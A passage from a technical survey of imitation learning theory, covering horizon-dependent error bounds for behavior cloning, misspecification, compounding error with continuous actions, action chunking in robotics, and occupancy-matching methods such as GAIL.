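$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;4R\,D^2\big(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi_E}\big)\;\le\;\frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},$$

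where the second inequality holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The square matters here. Bounding the loss by the total variation distance would take one line, but the guarantee on that distance shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{N}$.

Counting mistakes works as well as the logarithmic loss if the clone fits the recordings perfectly. Foster and colleagues point out that the two differ when training stops short of the optimum. A clone that still errs on a fraction $e$ of recorded steps can lose $RHe$, while an excess logarithmic loss of $e$ adds only a term of order $Re$. This comparison overstates the advantage of the logarithmic loss, because $e$ is an average over steps in the first case and a total over a run in the second. A firmer advantage is that the logarithmic loss also works for experts who choose their actions randomly.

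### Rates with and without shared parameters

The bound depends on the policy class through $\log|\Pi|$, which can itself vary with the horizon. Parameters are shared if the same numbers, such as the weights of one neural network, determine the actions at every step. Without sharing, the learner chooses a separate policy for each step $h$ from a class $\Pi_h$. The table gives Foster and colleagues' rates for a deterministic expert, without constants or the dependence on $\delta$. $N$ is the number of recordings, $H$ the number of steps, $R$ the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the class.

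| | Shared parameters | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse rewards ($R$ fixed) | $R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert \,/\, N$ | $HR\log(\max_h\lvert\Pi_h\rvert) \,/\, N$ |
| Dense rewards ($R = H$) | $H\log\lvert\Pi\rvert \,/\, N$ | $H^2\log(\max_h\lvert\Pi_h\rvert) \,/\, N$ |

Both columns follow from the formula $R\log|\Pi|/N$. With 100 states and two actions, there are $2^{100}$ deterministic policies that ignore the step number, so $\log|\Pi|$ is 69. If the policy can change at each of 100 steps, there are $2^{10{,}000}$ policies, and $\log|\Pi|$ is 6,931. One factor of $H$ in the quadratic rate therefore comes from learning $H$ separate policies, and the other comes from the larger total reward.

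For 100 states, 100 steps and 10,000 recordings, Rajaraman and colleagues' bound on the expected loss is 44 out of 100. If the expert has two actions and ignores the step number, Foster and colleagues' formula gives 5.8 out of 100 at 95 per cent confidence. For a task ten times as long, it gives 58 out of 1,000, the same share.

With dense rewards, no method can avoid the remaining factor of $H$ in general. Suppose each run stays in one of two states throughout, and the second state occurs with probability $1/N$. In that state, one of two actions earns 1 per step and the other earns nothing. A learner with $N$ runs never sees the second state about 37 per cent of the time, and then has to guess. A wrong guess loses $H$ in one run out of $N$, so the expected loss is about $0.18H/N$. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound of this order that holds even if the learner can query the expert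 and a wrong action reduces the total reward by at most 1.

This limits how much DAgger can help when parameters are shared across steps. Its bound is then of order $uH\log|\Pi|/N$, where $u$ is the recoverability, which improves on $H\log|\Pi|/N$ only if $u$ is well below 1. With a separate policy for each step, DAgger replaces a factor of $H$ with $u$, which can be a large gain. Querying the expert can also help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. Foster and colleagues construct two-step tasks in which the expert's first action is random and very hard to model, but a simple second action repairs any mistake. DAgger needs only a few episodes to learn the repair, while a learner that has only recordings must model the first action.

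### Experts who act at random

Many experts vary their actions in the same state. (Merged recordings from several deterministic experts look like this too.) For a random expert, a clone with shared parameters has a loss of at most order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{R\log N\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\big[(V_h(s_h)-Q_h(s_h,a_h))^2\big].$$

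Here $V_h$ is the expert's expected reward from step $h$ onwards before it picks an action at that step, and $Q_h$ is the expected reward after it has picked one. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the reward depends on the expert's random choices. It is zero for a deterministic expert and never exceeds $R^2$.

Suppose the expert in a 100-step task tosses a fair coin at the first step to choose between a branch worth 100 and a branch worth 0, so $\sigma^2$ is 2,500. If the expert instead tosses a fair coin at every step for a reward of 1 or 0, $\sigma^2$ is 25, and the first term of the bound is a tenth as large.

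The first example shows why dense rewards can require a quadratic number of recordings. With $N$ recordings, a learner can't reliably tell a fair coin from one whose bias is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, and an error of that size lowers the total reward by about $H/\sqrt{N}$. To keep the loss below a fixed amount, $N$ must grow like $H^2$. Foster and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case, even with only two candidate policies and access to the expert during training. As a share of the total reward, however, the loss is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ for any horizon.

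If no single action changes the expert's expected reward by more than a constant $\tilde u$ in either direction, then $\sigma^2$ is at most $\tilde u^2H$. Under the variance-dependent bound, the number of recordings needed for a fixed loss then grows linearly with $H$ instead of quadratically. The second example satisfies this condition with $\tilde u = 1/2$.

### Noisy recordings and continuous actions

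All these bounds compare the clone with the expert who made the recordings, slips included. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a learner that has to match a clean expert but sees recordings in which a random action replaces the clean one with probability $\eta$ at each step. They prove that the number of recordings needed can grow like $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, even if the noise distribution is known exactly and the learner's policy class contains the clean expert. For example, if a state the learner needs to see comes only after $H$ correct actions in a row, only a fraction $(1-\eta)^H$ of the recordings reaches it. With 1 per cent noise, this is about one in three for 100 steps and one in 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

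If the learner can instead act for itself and ask the noisy expert about each state it reaches, the amount of data it needs is polynomial in $H$. Sriraman and colleagues tested this on language models in two tasks: adding 31 numbers modulo 7, where 20 per cent of the expert's actions were noisy, and solving mathematical word problems, where the teacher was made more random than usual. Their query-based method clearly outperformed cloning when the teacher was noisy and was competitive with it when the teacher was clean.

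Continuous actions cause a different problem. If a deterministic expert steers at 3.127 degrees and the clone at 3.128, they disagree, so a clone that is this close at every step still has $\rho = 1$. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, analyse the common remedy of rounding each action to one of finitely many values. The clone then keeps Foster and colleagues' rates for dense rewards with shared parameters, plus a rounding error that more recordings can't remove. This error grows only polynomially with $H$ if the system damps small disturbances and the rounded policy's action probabilities change smoothly with the state.

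### Experiments that vary the horizon

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction by varying a task's length while keeping the expert's average total reward at or below 1. In each case, they trained a clone from random weights, using the expert's network architecture so that the clone could represent the expert's policy.

In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk by controlling continuous forces at six joints. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, the clone sees the screen and chooses among nine actions. Both experts were neural networks that had learned by trial and error, and Foster and colleagues made them deterministic for the recordings. As the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps, the loss for a given number of recordings stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell somewhat in BeamRider. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer recordings helped in BeamRider because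 they contain more state-action pairs.

In two other tasks, the loss did rise with the horizon. The rise was slight in a simple driving game with obstacles. It was clear in a language task, where a small six-layer transformer had to complete a string of three kinds of bracket so that every bracket closed in the right order, and the horizon was the number of symbols required. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert becoming more complex as the strings grow, which raises $\log|\Pi|$ even though the transformer shares its parameters across steps. A "horizon-independent" bound can therefore still grow with the horizon if a longer task needs a more complicated policy. They also show that the product of the norms of the expert's weight matrices grows with $H$, much more so for brackets than for driving. This is an indirect measure of complexity, so their explanation is plausible but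 not established.

*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result on similar walking tasks with a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. The experts saw the full state of the simulator, while the clones saw only the three most recent observations. With total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the clones' loss rose strongly as the horizon increased from 50 to 450, while the loss of policies trained with DAgger rose less. The paper also divides the losses by the average error in predicting the expert's actions, so its plots show the loss per unit of copying error.

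The two sets of experiments suggest that misspecification, where the learner's policy class does not contain the expert's policy, may be a more fundamental source of horizon dependence than a shortage of recordings. But the experiments also differ in other ways, including the tasks and the loss function. The loss function alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because Foster and colleagues found that squared error, which Song and colleagues used, did about as well as the logarithmic loss on Walker2d. Still, neither group varied misspecification alone within one task, so the evidence that it is the cause is only suggestive.

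### When the class does not contain the expert

Misspecification is common in practice. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human driver at a junction who understands hand gestures that a car's software can't recognise. A robot may also lack the joints to repeat a human movement. Recording more demonstrations doesn't help with either problem.

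An example shows how this brings back the dependence on the horizon. Suppose a learner must choose between two imperfect policies for a task of 1,000 steps. Policy A copies the expert perfectly except in fog, which affects one run in a thousand. In fog, it gives the expert's action a probability of 0.1 at each step. Policy B gives the expert's action a probability of 0.998 at every step of every run.

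Policy A's average logarithmic loss per run is 0.001 × 1,000 × 2.303, or about 2.30. Policy B's is 1,000 × 0.002, or about 2.00. Cloning therefore selects B, even with unlimited recordings. If the first mistake ends all reward, B is much worse, because it departs from the expert in 86 per cent of runs and A in only 0.1 per cent. The logarithmic loss penalises A at every foggy step, even though mistakes after the first do no further harm.

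Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that the squared Hellinger distance between the clone's runs and the expert's can be about $H$ times that of the best policy in the class. They also prove an upper bound of order $H\log W$ times the best squared distance, plus terms that shrink with more data. Here $W$ bounds how many times more probable an action can be under the expert than under a policy in the class. The factor in the upper bound also depends on the confidence required.

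The ρ-estimator, a statistical method, reduces the factor to a constant. It compares the probabilities that pairs of policies give to whole runs and limits how much any one run can count, so a few foggy runs can't outweigh the rest. In the example, it would choose A. However, it requires a search over pairs of policies, which Rohatgi and colleagues consider impractical for general policy classes. They also show that, if each step has its own policy, any method that fits the steps one after another must have a factor of order $H$. Unlike the result for the logarithmic loss, this one is weak for long tasks, because the best squared distance in the tasks used for the proof is $2^{-H}$, and even $H$ times that is negligible when $H$ is large.

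Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the factor of $H$ comes from the choice of distance. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between whole runs, which is the average excess logarithmic loss. They prove that the clone's divergence is at most a constant times the lowest in the class, plus an estimation error that grows with $H$ but shrinks with more data. This guarantee is reassuring only if the lowest divergence is small. In the fog example, B has the lowest divergence, so cloning meets the guarantee even though it departs from the expert in 86 per cent of runs.

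Even the best available policy can get worse as the horizon grows. Song and colleagues analyse a sensor that may misreport the state with probability $q$ at each step. If the state changes unpredictably, earlier readings are useless, and in the worst case every policy that relies on the sensor differs from the expert by an amount of order $qH$ over a run of $H$ steps, up to a constant limit. If the state changes deterministically, an ideal learner that combines all its past and current readings keeps its total error of order $q$ at any horizon.

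### Distance from the front for a single expert

Like the quadratic bound, the Hellinger bound holds for every objective at once. If the learner's class contains a deterministic Pareto-optimal expert and the total reward on each objective lies between 0 and $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the clone is an ε-Pareto policy with a margin of $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/N$. With 100 states, two actions and 10,000 recordings, the margin is 5.8 per cent of $R$ on every objective, whether the task lasts 100 steps or 10,000. As a fraction of $R$, the margin depends on the number of recordings and the complexity of the class, so the length of the task matters only if a longer task needs a larger class. If the expert is not in the class, the margin can grow with the horizon again.

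A Pareto-optimal expert who acts at random is easier to copy, as measured by a suitably weighted sum of the objectives, than the worst-case bound implies. Lu and colleagues proved that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the objectives. The expert therefore randomises only between actions that are equally good under those weights, so $\sigma^2$ is zero for the weighted reward, and the clone's loss in weighted reward shrinks like $1/N$, up to a logarithmic factor. If this loss is below $\varepsilon$ and the weights sum to 1, the clone is ε-Pareto, because any policy that beat it by $\varepsilon$ on every objective would also beat the expert on the weighted sum. This is consistent with the lower bound of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ because, as Cao and Xie note, that bound allows for a suboptimal expert.

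The clone's error on each objective can still shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, in which case the error moves the clone along the front. In the fork game, suppose the expert follows the coin-tossing policy, which earns (0.46, 0.46). A clone that has seen 100 choices at the fork will typically get the probability of going left wrong by about 5 percentage points. If it goes left 55 per cent of the time, it earns (0.496, 0.424). This trade-off differs from the expert's but is still on the Pareto front.

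## Continuous actions and exponential error growth

A robot arm takes real-valued commands, such as joint angles or forces. Even a very accurate clone of a deterministic expert gives different commands from the expert in every run, so the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of their runs is at its maximum of 2. Foster and colleagues' bound on the loss then becomes $8R$, which is useless because the loss can't exceed $R$.

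More recordings do not help a learner match a continuous action exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give the example of a learner estimating a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. With $n$ exact samples, the learner can get the typical error down to about $1/n$, but in the worst case it still misses the exact value at a new point with probability 1, whatever $n$ is.

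An alternative is to measure the distance between the clone's action and the expert's. Let $\epsilon$ be this distance, summed over the steps and averaged over the expert's runs. If changing one action by a small amount changes the total cost of the rest of the clone's run by at most $\kappa$ times that amount, the clone's loss is at most $\kappa\epsilon$. This bound is useful for a long task only if $\kappa$ stays small, which depends on how the machine and the clone together respond to a small disturbance.

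### Open-loop and closed-loop stability

A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a nudge without anyone correcting it. Engineers call such a system open-loop stable. If two copies start in slightly different states and receive the same preset commands, the difference between them fades. A broom balanced on a palm is not open-loop stable, but a skilled person can keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand. The broom and the person together are closed-loop stable.

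Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of both properties. For any two runs with states $x_t, x'_t$ and commands $u_t, u'_t$,

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1-x'_1\|+C\sum_{k=1}^{t}\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k-u'_k\|,$$

where $C\ge 1$ and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. With $C=1$ and $\rho=0.9$, a displacement of 1 mm shrinks to 0.35 mm in ten steps, and a command error of 1 mm at every step never adds up to more than 10 mm. For closed-loop stability, the policy controls the system and $u_t$ stands for a disturbance added to its action.

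If the clone keeps the system stable in this sense, $\kappa$ is at most $C(2+\ell)/(1-\rho)$, where $\ell$ limits how sharply the clone's action changes with the state. This bound does not depend on the horizon, so compounding is harmless. But the learner cannot determine from recordings whether its clone meets the condition, and the clone can fail to meet it even when the system is stable and the expert keeps it stable.

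### Two systems that produce the same recordings

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner's loss can grow exponentially with $H$ even when the system is open-loop stable, the expert keeps it closed-loop stable, and both are smooth and deterministic. They construct a family of tasks in which a supervised learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to some small $\epsilon_n$ with $n$ recordings. Yet any learner that returns a policy of a common, simple type has an expected loss of order $1.05^H\epsilon_n$ on at least one task in the family, up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy may bend. They summarise this as a loss of $\exp(\Omega(H))$ times the training error, meaning that the exponent grows at least in proportion to $H$.

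The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for a horizon of 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. Halving the copying error offsets the growth from only about 14 extra steps. With discrete actions, the loss grows at most with the square of the horizon for a given error rate.

The core of the proof is a pair of systems, shown here for one choice of its parameter. The state consists of two numbers, $p$ and $q$, and the policy sends two commands, $u$ and $v$. The next state is

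$$\text{System 1:}\quad p' = 1.5p+0.75q+u,\qquad q'=-0.75p+v,$$
$$\text{System 2:}\quad p' = -0.875p+0.75q+u,\qquad q'=v.$$

Without commands, deviations from (0, 0) die out in both systems. Each system has an expert that cancels any deviation in one step. Expert 1 sends $u=-1.5p-0.75q$ and $v=0.75p$, while expert 2 sends $u=0.875p-0.75q$ and $v=0$.

Suppose every recording near the origin starts with $p=0$. Both experts then send $u=-0.75q$ and $v=0$, reach (0, 0) and stay there. The recordings from the two systems are identical, so the learner can't infer from them which system it will control.

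A smooth policy is nearly linear close to the origin, so a clone that has learned the recorded response sends $u=ap-0.75q$, where the recordings don't determine $a$. The terms with $q$ cancel, and each step multiplies $p$ by $1.5+a$ in system 1 and by $a-0.875$ in system 2. Deviations shrink in system 1 only if $a$ is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in system 2 only if it is between −0.125 and 1.875. These ranges don't overlap. The best compromise, $a=-0.3125$, makes deviations grow by about 19 per cent per step in either system, so a one-millimetre deviation becomes almost a metre in 40 steps.

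A clone can destabilise a system that is stable without control. In system 1, $q$ normally pulls $p$ back towards zero. The expert's recorded response cancels this pull, which does no harm because the expert also corrects $p$ directly. The clone learns to cancel the pull but not to correct $p$, because the direct correction never appears in its training data.

In the full construction, the first small deviation in $p$ arises in the half of the runs that start in another region, where the expert follows a curved function that the learner can estimate only to within about $\epsilon_n$. The expert lands exactly on the origin, while the clone lands slightly to one side. A learner could avoid the explosion by not copying the recorded response to $q$, but that departure directly adds to its loss, and this added loss sets the ceiling on the total.

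### When the lower bound does not apply

The theorem covers every method that learns only from recordings, including methods with access to the rewards. It restricts the policy, the learner's knowledge and the data. The policy must be smooth and Markovian (using only the current state). It must also be "simply stochastic", meaning that any randomness has the same distribution in every state, as when a robot adds fixed Gaussian noise to its commands.

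A one-dimensional example shows what other policies can do. Suppose every step multiplies $x$ by the same factor, either 1.1 or −1.1, and then adds the command, but the learner doesn't know which factor it is. A policy that alternates between the commands $-1.1x$ and $1.1x$ brings $x$ to exactly zero within two steps in either case. A policy that chooses between the two commands by coin toss at each step also does so with high probability, given a few more steps. A deterministic policy that depends only on $x$ can succeed too if it switches between the commands in bands that get narrower toward zero, but such a policy isn't smooth. Simchowitz and colleagues show that versions of all three avoid exponential error growth in their main construction, but don't claim that these policies work in general.

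A learner that knows the dynamics can also avoid exponential error growth, by discarding every policy that would destabilise the system. Better recordings can help too. In the pair above, a few recordings with $p\neq 0$ would be enough to tell the two cases apart. More generally, if the expert keeps the system stable and its states are spread smoothly enough in every direction, the loss of ordinary cloning with a smooth policy grows only in proportion to $H$, once the copying error is small. This holds even if the system is not open-loop stable.

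Without open-loop stability or well-spread data, no choice of policy prevents exponential error growth. In this setting, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $2^H\epsilon_n$, again up to a ceiling, on the error of any method that learns only from recordings of the expert. The bound requires the state dimension to grow only like $\log H$.

They also simulated the open-loop stable construction. As training went on, the clone's error on held-out recordings fell, but it performed worse when controlling the system. Random commands did better than all the learned policies. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better than an ordinary clone, and better still when it executed four or eight actions at a time.

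### Action chunking and deliberate disturbances

Action chunking is now standard practice in robot learning. A policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the next observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain how this can prevent errors from growing exponentially. The policy can't react to a deviation during a chunk, so the dynamics of an open-loop stable system damp it.

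Suppose the policy's reaction to a deviation can make it at most five times larger, and the system then shrinks it by 10 per cent per step. If the robot executes 16 actions between observations, the deviation at each observation is at most $5\times0.9^{16}$, or 0.93, times the one before. If the reaction could make it fifty times larger, 38 actions would be enough to shrink it between observations. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the policy's sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with long enough chunks, the total squared deviation from the expert's run is at most a constant times the squared copying error, at any horizon. They assume that the policy would stabilise the system it has implicitly learned, which may differ from the real one.

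In this account, the robot has to execute the chunk to avoid the lower bound. A policy that predicts 20 actions but executes only the first before observing again is still Markovian, and the bound still applies to it.

Whether a robot is open-loop stable depends partly on what its commands specify. If the policy sends target positions for the robot's hand and a fast built-in controller moves the arm there, the controller damps disturbances by itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this type of control on Tool Hang, a difficult simulated assembly task from the Robomimic benchmark, with a deterministic expert and full state information. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, but training the policy to predict further ahead had little lasting effect. Chunking severely hurt performance in HalfCheetah, a simulated runner without such a controller.

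For systems like HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues add a random disturbance to the expert's command when the robot executes it, but record the command the expert chose. The noisy recordings that Sriraman and colleagues studied contain the wrong action instead. Zhang and colleagues' recordings show how the expert returns to its course, much as Pomerleau's shifted camera images did for the test van, but no one has to calculate the right correction.

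If half the runs are disturbed, the squared deviation grows at most in proportion to the horizon, provided the expert keeps the system stable and everything is smooth. The undisturbed runs matter because the disturbed ones drift away from the expert's usual path. The disturbances can be equally strong in every direction, since the system amplifies them most in the directions where a clone's errors would also grow fastest. In HalfCheetah, this method worked about as well as DAgger, even though it never runs the learner during data collection. But Zhang and colleagues note that disturbing a robot may be undesirable in delicate work.

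### Delays in place of chunks

A policy that executes chunks makes fewer decisions and acts on older observations. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects with delayed policies, which make a new decision at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. If chunking worked by reducing the number of decisions, a delay alone should not help.

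Their main test was Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They trained diffusion policies on camera images and also used four Robomimic tasks. The table gives each method's success rate in per cent, with its best chunk length or delay.

| | Current observation only | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
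| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, the fixed delay did better than chunking. Lazzati and colleagues give a theoretical reason. They assume deterministic dynamics in which a difference in state or action never produces a larger difference in the next state, and policies whose actions in two states differ by no more than the states do. If a clone is a distance $d$ off course, its action can also be off by $d$, and the two errors can add, so the deviation can double at every step. In the worst case, the loss over $H$ steps is of order $2^H\epsilon$.

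When the clone chooses $k$ actions from one observation, each action can add at most $d$ to the deviation, where $d$ is the deviation at the time of the observation. Ignoring new copying errors, the deviation after $k$ steps is therefore at most $(k+1)d$. Over $H/k$ such chunks, this gives a bound of order $(k+1)^{H/k}\epsilon$. A policy with a delay of $k$ steps satisfies the same bound because it also reacts to an earlier state, when errors had had less time to build up.

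These bounds are still enormous. For 100 steps, $2^H$ is about $10^{30}$, and chunks of 20 reduce the factor to about 4 million. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' theorem, they assume no damping, so they explain why a delay might help but can't predict how well a robot will perform. For robots that move almost exactly to a commanded position, Lazzati and colleagues give much milder rates of order $H^2\epsilon$ without chunks or delays and $H^2\epsilon/k$ with them.

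Delays also help for a reason unrelated to compounding. On Libero-90, the human's current action was easiest to predict from the camera image from ten steps earlier. In one task, people moved the robot's hand to a drawer handle and paused there before pulling. A policy given only the current image has no record of how long it has paused, so at each step it moves with some probability and otherwise waits. A policy that acts on an older image can reproduce the pause. But the tasks where older images improved prediction most weren't generally the ones where chunking helped most, so Lazzati and colleagues concluded that compounding error also plays a part.

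On Robomimic's Tool Hang task, a fixed delay recovered only about half of the gain from chunking. Lazzati and colleagues propose implicit ensembling as a further explanation for the gain. A chunked policy learns to predict the same action from the current observation, from the previous one and so on, so it contains many predictors that make different mistakes. To use all these predictors without chunks, the researchers picked a new delay at random at every step. This came close to chunking or beat it on all the tasks in the table. On three tasks with a real robot arm, it matched or beat chunking, while a fixed delay generally did worse than chunking.

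On Tool Hang, averaging the predictions of the ensemble's members succeeded only 42.2 per cent of the time, less often than using a single fixed delay, although I would expect averaging to work at least as well.

The random choice itself therefore seems to matter, and the comparison with ordinary ensembles explains only part of the result. Ensembles of separately trained policies did raise the success rate on Transport, from 12.6 to 41.5 per cent. All these experiments used 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 per second, delayed policies no longer matched chunked ones.

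### How much of the failure is compounding?

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, put more weight on the demonstrators' use of past information. They trained diffusion policies to predict 15 actions from two camera frames, and varied how many of these the robot executed before the policy made a new prediction from the latest frames. On four simulated tasks with human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best. When they replaced the human demonstrators with programs that used only information available to the policy, making a new prediction after every action was best or nearly so.

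In one of the tasks, in which a robot screws a leg onto a table, they then gave the program human habits, such as pauses of hidden length and repeated attempts to line up the leg. Longer execution was again an advantage. Policies that took new observations too often lined up the leg over and over without ever inserting it. This is misspecification in the sense used for discrete actions, because a policy with two frames of memory can't represent an expert who remembers more.

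Zeng and colleagues tested compounding error directly on the same task. With 100 demonstrations from the program without human habits, executing four actions at a time worked best, as expected if errors compound. From 200 demonstrations upwards, more data made little difference to the best number of actions to execute at a time. Three rounds of 40 corrections each, using a DAgger-like procedure, shifted the best number slightly for this program and not noticeably for the one with human habits.

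Giving the policies a longer memory had a larger effect. For policies trained on human demonstrations with a memory of 16 to 20 frames, executing one or two actions at a time became best. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with human habits, the best long-memory policy succeeded 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 90.6 per cent for the best two-frame policy.

These findings conflict with Zhang and colleagues' result on Tool Hang, where chunking helped even though the expert used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations. Zhang and colleagues trained on at most 100 runs, which may have been too few to keep errors from compounding. Their expert also succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time, and keeping only its successful runs may have made the recorded behaviour depend on the past. The amount of data could also partly explain why the findings differ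 from those of Lazzati and colleagues, who had 50 demonstrations per task on Libero-90 and report that policies with a long memory usually perform very poorly.

The lower bounds prove that errors can grow exponentially even in a system that looks harmless, however carefully the policy is fitted to the recordings. They don't show how often real robots resemble the pair of systems above. The robot experiments suggest that, with a few hundred demonstrations and a controller that tracks positions, much of the benefit of chunking comes from imitating people whose actions depend on what they did earlier. But Zeng and colleagues tested compounding on only one task, and success rates don't show how fast errors grow within a run. Compounding remains the more serious concern when data is scarce or the policy controls forces directly.

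### Losing both speed and energy

A clone of a Pareto-optimal expert stays close to the front as long as it keeps the system stable, because small copying errors then change its return on each objective only slightly. If the clone destabilises the system, its return can fall on every objective at once.

In the pair of systems, for example, let the two objectives be speed, meaning a small total deviation from (0, 0), and low energy use, measured by the squares of the commands. Expert 1 is the only policy for system 1 that removes every deviation in one step from every state, so it is Pareto-optimal, with all the weight on speed. An engineer who cared more about energy would tune the controller to make gentler corrections.

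Once the clone with $a=-0.3125$ is off course, its deviation grows by 19 per cent per step. Its commands grow at the same rate, so its energy use grows by 41 per cent per step. A policy that sends no commands uses no energy and lets every deviation die out. In a long enough task, this policy therefore dominates the clone of a Pareto-optimal expert.

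## Matching the occupancy measure of a single expert

Cloning trains a policy to copy the expert's actions in states the expert visited, without accounting for where the policy's own actions lead. In occupancy matching, the learner runs its policy in the environment, counts how often it visits each state-action pair, and adjusts the policy until the counts resemble the expert's.

The fork game shows how matching differs from cloning. Suppose ten recordings of expert A contain one episode that starts at L and nine that start at the fork, eight of which reach L. None visits R, so cloning has no basis for choosing an action there. The recordings average 0.9 left turns at the fork and 0.9 exits at L per episode. A learner that copies these actions and exits at R averages 0.8 left turns, 0.82 exits at L and 0.1 exits at R, so its counts differ from the recorded ones by 0.28 in total. If it goes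 back from R instead, it averages 0.9 left turns, 0.91 exits at L and 0.1 moves back, and the total difference is 0.11. Matching therefore favours going back, as A would, even though A never does so in the recordings.

### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng introduced apprenticeship learning, an early form of matching, in 2004. An engineer lists some features of each step, such as the car's speed or its distance from the car ahead, and the learner looks for a policy whose expected feature totals equal the expert's. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, equal totals mean equal returns, whatever the weights are. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes this method as minimising the Euclidean distance between the learner's totals and the expert's.

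Syed and colleagues instead minimise the learner's largest shortfall on any single feature. If the features are the objectives, their learner can do better than the expert, which is how it improved on the "Fast" driver. This kind of method also scales better with the number of features. According to Xu and colleagues, going from 2 features to 200 multiplies the number of recordings in Abbeel and Ng's guarantee by about 760, but only by about 8 in the guarantee for a game-theoretic method of this kind.

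Matching features works only if the list includes the features that matter to the expert. Suppose the only feature in the fork game is whether the player reaches an exit. Experts A and B both do so in 91 per cent of episodes, so B's policy matches A's perfectly on this feature but earns nothing on the objective A cares about. More generally, Ho and Ermon note that the learner is not guaranteed to imitate the expert if no cost function built from the features explains the expert's behaviour.

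### GAIL step by step

Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning or GAIL, replaces the engineer's list with a neural network called a discriminator. For each state-action pair, the discriminator gives a number $D(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the learner and not from the expert. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs.
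2. Adjust the discriminator slightly, so that $D$ rises on the learner's pairs and falls on the expert's.
3. Treat $\log D(s,a)$ as the cost of each step, and change the policy to lower the expected total cost, with a limit on how far its action probabilities can move in one round.

The two networks are playing a game over the quantity

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu^{\pi}(s,a)\log D(s,a)+\sum_{s,a}\mu^{\pi_E}(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big),$$

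which the discriminator tries to raise and the policy tries to lower. For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is $D=\mu^{\pi}/(\mu^{\pi}+\mu^{\pi_E})$. A pair that only the learner visits then costs 0, a pair that both visit equally often costs −0.69, and a pair that the expert visits nine times as often costs −2.3. The policy therefore moves towards whatever it does too rarely. Because step 3 counts all later costs as well, an action that leads back to the expert's usual states is attractive even if the expert never took it.

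Because the cost $\log D$ is never positive, each extra step lowers the total cost. In a task that can end early, this gives the learner an incentive to prolong the run, even if the expert finished quickly. Ho and Ermon's analysis avoids this problem by assuming runs that never end.

### How the regulariser sets the distance

GAIL grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a cost function under which the expert does better than every other policy. With few recordings and a free choice of cost function $c$, this would overfit, so Ho and Ermon add a regulariser $\psi(c)$, a penalty that makes some cost functions less acceptable than others. They prove that inferring a cost function in this way and then finding the best policy for it has the same result as minimising

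$$d_\psi(\mu^\pi,\mu^{\pi_E})=\max_{c}\Big(\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu^\pi(s,a)-\mu^{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a)-\psi(c)\Big)$$

minus a bonus for randomness, which makes the solution unique.

The maximisation assigns a high cost to state-action pairs that the learner visits more often than the expert does. The regulariser $\psi$ limits these costs, and therefore how strongly the objective penalises a given mismatch. Each choice of $\psi$ thus defines a different distance between occupancy measures.

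| Costs that the regulariser allows | What the learner minimises |
|---|---|
| Any cost, without penalty | Nothing short of an exact match will do |
| Weighted sums of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1 | Euclidean distance between feature totals (Abbeel and Ng) |
| Weighted averages of features | Largest excess cost on any one feature (Syed and colleagues) |
| Any cost between −1 and 1 | Summed absolute difference between the occupancy measures |
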